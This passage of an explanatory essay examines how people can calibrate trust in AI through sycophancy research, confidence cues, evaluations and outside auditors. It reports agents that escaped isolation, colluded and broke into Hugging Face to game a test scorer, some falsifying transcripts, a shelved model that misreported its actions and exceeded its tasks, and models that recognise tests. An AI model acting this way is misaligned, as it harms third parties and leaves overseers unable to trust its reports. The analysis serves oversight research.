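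The companies did not comment directly on the study when it came out, but Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. Companies have some reason to limit flattery, because it embarrasses them when it is obvious. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. Users are less likely to complain about flattery they mistake for objectivity, as Cheng's participants did.

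The remedy can be technically simple. Naveed and Fain raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9% with written instructions alone, and the model's score on ordinary knowledge questions hardly changed. But the company would get lower ratings. The flattery did people little harm, at least in a second study, in which 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails and the emails ended up about equally good with each.

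Friends can correct what a flattering chatbot says, provided people still ask them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which included a trial with 1,400 American adults, suggests that this protection may weaken as people use such chatbots.

### Confident and fluent wording

A person's confident answer is some evidence of knowledge, because most people hesitate when they are unsure. A language model can describe a drug interaction just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. The probability the model assigns to its answer often gives some indication of whether the answer is correct, but users don't normally see it.

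*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones, compared with the model's own probabilities. The researchers showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

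People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The questions covered the models' high-confidence and low-confidence answers about evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so someone used to easier questions could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

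In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations by saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Different people saw the same answer with different wording, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People were still more confident in an answer when the model said it was surer. A company could therefore raise users' trust just by instructing its chatbot to sound sure.

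Because people respond to how an answer is worded, honest wording is useful. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements from this experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability. In this subset, people were better at recognising which answers were right, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. They didn't answer more questions correctly, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. But the woman with the headache could use an honest "not sure" as a reason to ring the night line.

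These models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but users still have the same difficulty wherever they can't check the content. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 people judged answers to medical questions, written either by doctors on a health website or by a language model. They found even the model's answers that physicians had rated inaccurate about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They were also inclined to follow the inaccurate answers, including advice that could have harmed them or led them to seek care they didn't need.

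Showing people the evidence helps only if they can use it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people texts beside translations that were either easier to read or more faithful to the original. For simple stories, people rated the faithful translations higher. For literary and philosophical prose, they showed no clear preference, even though they could see the original. Early translation programs often wrote clumsily, so smooth prose used to be a sign of a better program. Now that nearly all of them write smoothly, readers have to compare the translation's meaning with the original's, which many can't do when the text is difficult.

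### Explanations

An explanation should help a user decide whether to accept an answer. It can do so only if it is harder for the system to produce a good explanation for a wrong answer than for a right one.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models first answered a multiple-choice question and were then asked to explain their answer, so they explained wrong answers as readily as right ones. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words. Short explanations made people more confident than seeing only the answer and how sure the model was. But longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the extra confidence must have gone to both.

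Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and the model was right in 39% of the cases where they chose a different one. Since the models were right about half the time overall, these figures imply that participants accepted about 86% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones.

It was reasonable for people to accept so many of the model's answers. When they overruled it, only 33% of their own answers were right, so they would have done slightly better to accept its answers there too. Most had no expert knowledge of the subjects, and similar people in earlier research got about 35% of such questions right unaided. They needed a way to recognise the half of the model's answers that were wrong, and the explanations did not give them one.

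Explanations don't always make a system look better. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that summarised a post, and in some cases also tagged its topic and checked its facts. Half the users also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis". The panel didn't reliably change how intelligent the assistant seemed, or how users judged its ability, integrity or benevolence. These users saw only a brief display and had little at stake. Steyvers's participants faced hard questions they couldn't answer themselves, so they may have been more inclined to turn to the explanation for help.

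An explanation is more useful when it contains something the user can check. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that ibuprofen is safe because it acts on pain and has no effect on bleeding. This is false, but it sounds sensible, and she can't tell from the explanation alone. If the chatbot instead claims that the leaflet in the ibuprofen box lists the combination as safe, she can read the leaflet and find the warning about blood thinners.

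### Human-like design

Many companies give their chatbots names, faces and a friendly manner, hoping people will trust the software as they trust other people. Research on robots and vehicles offers some support for this approach. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) cites an analysis of many robot experiments that found human-likeness had a robust positive effect on trust.

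Their own experiment with a chatbot found no such effect. They had 1,256 people ask an AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was named either "David" or a code such as "bot#156", its picture showed a man or a computer, and its manner was friendly or mechanical, making eight versions. None of the three features clearly changed people's trust in its competence or its goodwill. But people who felt that the adviser was human-like trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill.

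One explanation is that people who like an adviser rate it higher on everything. Another is that the design was too weak, since the most human-like version seemed only 0.57 points more human than the most machine-like one on a seven-point scale. Even if the correlations were entirely causal, a difference of that size would raise trust in competence by about 0.12 points and trust in goodwill by about 0.24. With about 157 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed effects that small. It therefore rules out a large effect of names and photographs, but an adviser that seemed far more human might still gain trust.

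Describing a product in human terms doesn't reliably raise trust either. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of imaginary products, such as two health apps or two drones. One description in each pair used human language, such as the verbs "know" and "decide", and the other avoided it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human description, though there were some exceptions. In one of the studies, 71 of the 111 people who chose a recommendation system called IntelliTrade had seen the description that gave it mental abilities. But people were choosing between two different products, and many said they chose based on what was at stake or which product seemed the lesser evil.

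In Cheng's first experiment, a human style did not by itself raise trust in the adviser, and flattery raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was human. Perhaps flattery is easier to recognise when it comes with a show of affection.

The link between seeming human and being trusted also varies with people's knowledge and the kind of trust. In Reani's experiment, it was weaker among people who thought they knew a lot about finance. In the Reddit assistant experiment, after the researchers allowed for how intelligent the assistant seemed, people who found it more human-like also thought it more benevolent, but not reliably more able or honest.

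All these experiments measured trust in a system whose quality stayed the same. Work by de Visser and colleagues, which the Reddit study cites, addressed the possibility that human-like design makes people slower to lose trust when a system becomes less reliable. This is compatible with the studies that found no effect, because users could trust a chatbot called David and one with a number equally at first, then forgive David more mistakes. If so, human-like design would do most of its harm after a bad update, when users most need to notice the change.

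### How to tell whether a cue carries information

Users can often find out with a few extra questions whether a cue varies with a system's quality.

Asking a chatbot about the same quarrel again from the opposite side can test its approval, as well as expose inconsistent moral advice. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 quarrels. The default version of their model cleared both sides in 25% of them, the strongly agreeable version in 63%, and even the version that put accuracy first in 19%. Some of these verdicts may be right, since sometimes neither side is to blame.

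People who want an honest opinion of their work can also hide what they think of it. Excluding ties, the default version's feedback was more positive 95% of the time when the user claimed to like the text, and 80% of the time when she claimed to have written it. When she claimed that someone else had written it, the feedback was more positive 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the remark made no difference.

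It takes a longer test to find out whether confident wording is a sign of accuracy. The pharmacist could ask the chatbot 100 questions whose answers she knows and sort the replies by how sure they sound. Suppose 57 of the 60 confident replies are right, but only 26 of the 40 hesitant ones. The chatbot's confidence is then a useful guide to accuracy, and she can tell her customers to check the hesitant answers first. If about 83% of each group were right, her customers should ignore how sure the chatbot sounds.

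A user can test a chatbot's explanation by opening a new conversation and asking it to explain why the opposite answer is correct. If the second explanation is as convincing as the first, she shouldn't count either as evidence, though she can still check any facts they mention.

Designers considering a feature can test it by repeating the three-step experiment on earned trust, which compares people's trust in an accurate version of the system and a poor one, with and without the feature. The figures below are invented examples in which the feature is a name and a photograph.

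| Average trust out of 7 | Right 90% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without name and photograph | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| With name and photograph | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

The feature raised trust in the accurate version by 0.4 points and in the poor version by 1.6, and users now hardly distinguish between the two. A designer who tested only the accurate version would miss this and might call the feature a success. Wording that matched the chatbot's real confidence should lower trust in the poor version more than in the accurate one, because the poor version would have to express doubt more often.

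## How can outsiders check a system, and who should vouch for it?

A user can learn a good deal about a chatbot's accuracy by asking it questions whose answers she knows, but she can't learn much about its aims that way. A system that has behaved well so far may have good aims, or it may have aims that haven't yet given it a reason to behave differently.

Suppose one assistant books holidays to find its user the best trip, and another to get high ratings from her. As long as she can see everything that matters about a trip, both will choose the same flights, so she can't tell which assistant she has, even after a thousand good bookings. But if a booking mistake left her without travel insurance and she was unlikely to notice, the first would tell her and the second might keep quiet. If it did, and she never needed the insurance, she would never find out. Alignment trust therefore depends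 on other people, who can set up such cases or look for them where users can't.

### Four kinds of evidence about aims

In a behavioural test, researchers create a situation in which good and bad aims lead to different conduct, for example by giving an agent an easy chance to cheat when nobody seems to be watching. They learn more if the agent cheats than if it doesn't, because models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and a model with bad aims could behave well until the test is over.

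Clean test results can be much weaker evidence if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model has bad aims, and that such a model would misbehave in half the situations it thinks are real. If it never recognises a test, ten clean results reduce the chance of bad aims to about 1 in 4,000. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the same results reduce the chance only to 13%. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 20% however many tests the researchers run.

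Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, although a model can do serious harm while the developer is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on how closely the developer monitors its models and what it does when one misbehaves, which testing the model alone doesn't reveal.

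Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, for example by looking for patterns of activity that accompany deception. In principle, this could expose an aim the model has never acted on. But researchers learn to recognise these patterns from cases they already understand, and an unfamiliar kind of deception might look different. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. An admission of deception in that reasoning is strong evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of honesty, because the model may leave out what drove its choice.

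Records of real use show what a system did with real customers and real tools. Because nobody staged these interactions, there is no test for the system to recognise. But the conversations are private, so outsiders rarely see them, and most give a system with bad aims no opportunity to act differently from one with good aims.

A report of a single serious incident can disprove a belief about a system, even if thousands of days without trouble had seemed to support it. The number of reported incidents is harder to interpret, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more misconduct than one that doesn't. A low count may mean well-behaved agents or poor monitoring.

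### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could pass tasks they couldn't solve.

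OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An agent that aims to do honest work and one that aims to pass by any means may behave identically on a task they can solve, but the unsolved tasks revealed the difference. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and carried on.

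The attack is good evidence that these models would break rules and harm a third party to pass a test, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to harm or deceive people. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that agents tried hard to fool the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

How much this should worry OpenAI's customers depends on what they use. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did about 95% of the work. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol did the other 5% or so, running without the filters that normally restrict it in cybersecurity. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen learns almost nothing from this about the answer she will get, but it is a good deal more informative for a company that plans to leave an agent alone overnight with internet access and a very hard task.

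Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company made its involvement public on 21 July. Disclosing this within a day of making the connection is some evidence of OpenAI's honesty, though keeping quiet would have been risky once Hugging Face had started investigating.

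OpenAI's competence looks worse. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages during training since 12 May. One team noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. These admissions are believable because OpenAI had good reason to leave them out. It also searched old training records with an improved monitoring program and found that this kind of misconduct had been increasing during training. It had improved the program using lessons from the investigation, so the program may not be as good at catching new kinds of misconduct.

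People disagree about whether the failure should also reduce trust in OpenAI's aims. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety. These are allegations, and the missed warnings alone can't settle the question, because a well-meaning company that was overwhelmed would have missed the same warnings as one that didn't want to slow down.

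### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They interviewed nine researchers and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI supplied the transcripts, so the investigators checked whether it had left any out. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. If OpenAI had held back many of the relevant agents' transcripts, the investigators would have found messages with no matching transcript. Readers can therefore trust this part of the findings without relying only on OpenAI's word.

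Other parts of the investigation depended more on OpenAI. The company set the period under investigation, which excluded the earlier misconduct in training and the later intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions didn't cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or how well the company was investigating itself. The investigators couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, but they won the right to state whether it had removed anything important.

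The evidence was also imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

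The investigation provides good evidence for its account of what the agents did that week, but very little about OpenAI's other models or its repairs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need much more, including running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become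 less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The July attack had shown that persistence could lead to such actions.

The public can't use this model, so it is more useful to ask what the decision implies about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already begun to release. Astra was less deceptive than the newer model in OpenAI's tests, but the newer one failed, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra is honest. The UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

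The decision is more informative about the developer. Test results are more credible when a bad one can stop a launch, and OpenAI gave up a launch that it presumably expected to earn money. That is better evidence than a promise to take safety seriously. But the decision came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when another scandal would have been unusually damaging, so it doesn't show what the company would do without a recent scandal. Outsiders also can't see how strict OpenAI's standard was, or by how much the older model had passed it.

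### Who should vouch?

A pharmacist's recommendation can earn a customer's trust in a chatbot only if the pharmacist would have said something different about a worse one. The same applies to anyone who vouches for an AI system. They need access and competence to notice its faults, and independence to report them. They are more likely to report faults if they face a penalty for getting it wrong.

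Limiting an evaluator's access weakens a clean report as much as limiting its freedom to publish. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious fault. If an evaluator who would find the fault 90% of the time and always report it gives a clean report, the chance falls to 2.4%. If the evaluator were free to report only half the faults it found, a clean report would lower the chance only to about 12%. The result would be the same if the evaluator could publish everything but had so little access that it found only 45% of faults.

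Developers vouch for their own models in system cards, documents published with a model that describe the company's tests and their results. Nobody has better access to the model or knows it better. But a developer chooses which tests to run and loses sales if the results look bad, so the problems it reports are more credible than its reassurances.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but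 it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure. He has a point about coverage. A small team can still find important faults, but if it reports none in an area it had no time to examine, that is not evidence that the area has none.

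OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, meaning training in which the model is rewarded for good results.
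- Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its stay as six weeks.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. Critics think the company has fallen well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

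An evaluator's terms for publishing matter as much as its access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo accepted. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a real safeguard, because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't check can give less weight to its reassurance. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator that might want to sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

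Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks evaluators must meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The list includes no penalty for evaluators whose findings are wrong. Embedded evaluators mostly risk their reputations. They also depend on the goodwill of the developers, who choose them and could decline to invite them back.

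Government institutes don't sell a product or need the developer's money. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they found users could trick the model into giving answers its safeguards should have blocked. The British institute's result on GPT-6 Astra was just as unwelcome to that model's developer. But the American institute tested models under voluntary agreements, which a company can leave, and an institute's priorities can change when the government does.

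A company can cancel a voluntary audit it expects to fail. Illinois addresses this in SB 315 by requiring auditors by law. Large AI companies promised in September, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but that promise is not legally binding.

Legally requiring an audit doesn't ensure that the auditor is honest. The best evidence comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The law there already required factories to have auditors, but the factories chose and paid them, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors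 were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI audits are harder because an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, but auditors would probably still be more honest if the companies they audit didn't choose and pay them.

| Who vouches | Access | Independence | Competence | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
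| Developer, in a system card | Complete | None | High | Lawsuits and lost customers |
| Embedded evaluators | Deep, within limits the developer sets | The developer chooses them | High, but teams are small | Damage to reputation |
| Government institute | Whatever developers agree to | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | High in areas such as cybersecurity | Public and political criticism |
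| Auditor required by law | Depends on the law | Weak if the developer picks and pays | Still to be proven for AI | Can be legal as well as reputational |
| Certification label | Often limited to documents | Weak if applicants pay | Varies widely | Usually small |

No row is strong in every column, and the weaknesses differ, so several kinds of check work better than one. For example, an embedded team could find out what a company's monitoring missed, while an institute tests the released model without asking the company what to look for. Combining checks helps less if all the checkers rely on the same records, or on the same AI model to read them.

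### Do labels produce earned trust?

Few people will read an evaluator's findings, so some propose a label, like the ones on food or electrical goods. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews with 12 others, labels seemed better at easing worries about data protection than about how well a system performs.

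The survey can't show whether that trust was earned, because people responded to the label, not to any difference between good and bad systems. They would presumably have trusted a bad system more too if it had carried the label, so whether the trust is earned depends on which systems get the label.

Experience with website certification is discouraging. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that sites carrying a well-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The organisation behind the seal did little checking, and a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than one that people already trust.

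A label could still lead to earned trust if weak systems reliably failed to get it and systems that got worse lost it. For AI, the certifier would have to name the version it tested, test again after each update, and say what the label covers. A woman who sees "trustworthy AI" beside a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen may think someone has checked the chatbot's medical accuracy, when the certifier has only reviewed how the company stores her data.

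### "Trustworthy AI" and well-placed trust

The European Union did much to make "trustworthy AI" an official term. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines, which aren't binding, set out seven requirements. A system should be safe and robust, protect people's data, treat people fairly, be transparent, and benefit society and the environment. People should be able to oversee it, and someone should be accountable for what it does.

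Thomas Metzinger, the group member who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", also thought it was useful to industry. In 2019 he described it as a marketing story that makes future customers feel safe, and complained that the group, in which industry was heavily represented, had turned its "red lines" for unacceptable uses into mere concerns. The worry is that a company can declare each item on the list addressed and sell its product as trustworthy, with the apparent backing of the European Union.

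The guidelines' requirements are demanding if someone enforces them. Under the guidelines, accountability includes letting auditors examine a system and giving redress to people it harms. But the guidelines leave it to companies to decide whether they comply. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* distinguishes between the values designers intend a system to have, those they succeed in building into it, and those that show in its effects. A company can truthfully report its intentions on all seven requirements even if no one has examined its system's effects.

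The guidelines also present trustworthiness partly as a way to get people to adopt AI. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that more trust is the wrong aim. The victims of a fraud, for example, would have been better off with less trust. People need well-placed trust, which goes only to the trustworthy. To place it well, they have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. In one of O'Neill's examples, she might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

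By this standard, a campaign to raise public trust in AI has value only if the systems deserve more trust than they get, and a warning succeeds if it makes people distrust a bad system. The standard also counts against publishing information for its own sake. O'Neill thinks that institutions should give people evidence they can use, and that a long technical document may leave them no better able to judge. She recommends that those who want trust make themselves vulnerable in return, as a shop does when it takes back goods without asking why. A developer takes a similar risk when it lets an evaluator publish findings without the developer's approval, but not when it buys a label that every applicant receives.

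Users who can't judge an AI system may also struggle to judge its evaluators, and they still have to trust someone. But an ordinary newspaper reader can find out who chose an evaluator, who paid it and whether it has ever published bad news, which is much easier than finding out what a model's goals are.
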